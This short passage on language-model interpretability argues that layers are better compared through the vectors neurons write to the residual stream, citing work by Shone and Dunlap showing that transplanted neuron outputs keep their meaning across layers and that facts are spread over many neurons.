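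To compare layers using neurons, researchers would have to follow the vector each neuron writes, because a neuron belongs to one layer and can't persist into the next. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which supports comparing directions at different depths. Tracking only neurons would also leave out attention, which writes to the same stream. A single neuron is also unlikely to hold a fact such as the capital of France, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons did represent concepts related to the fact.
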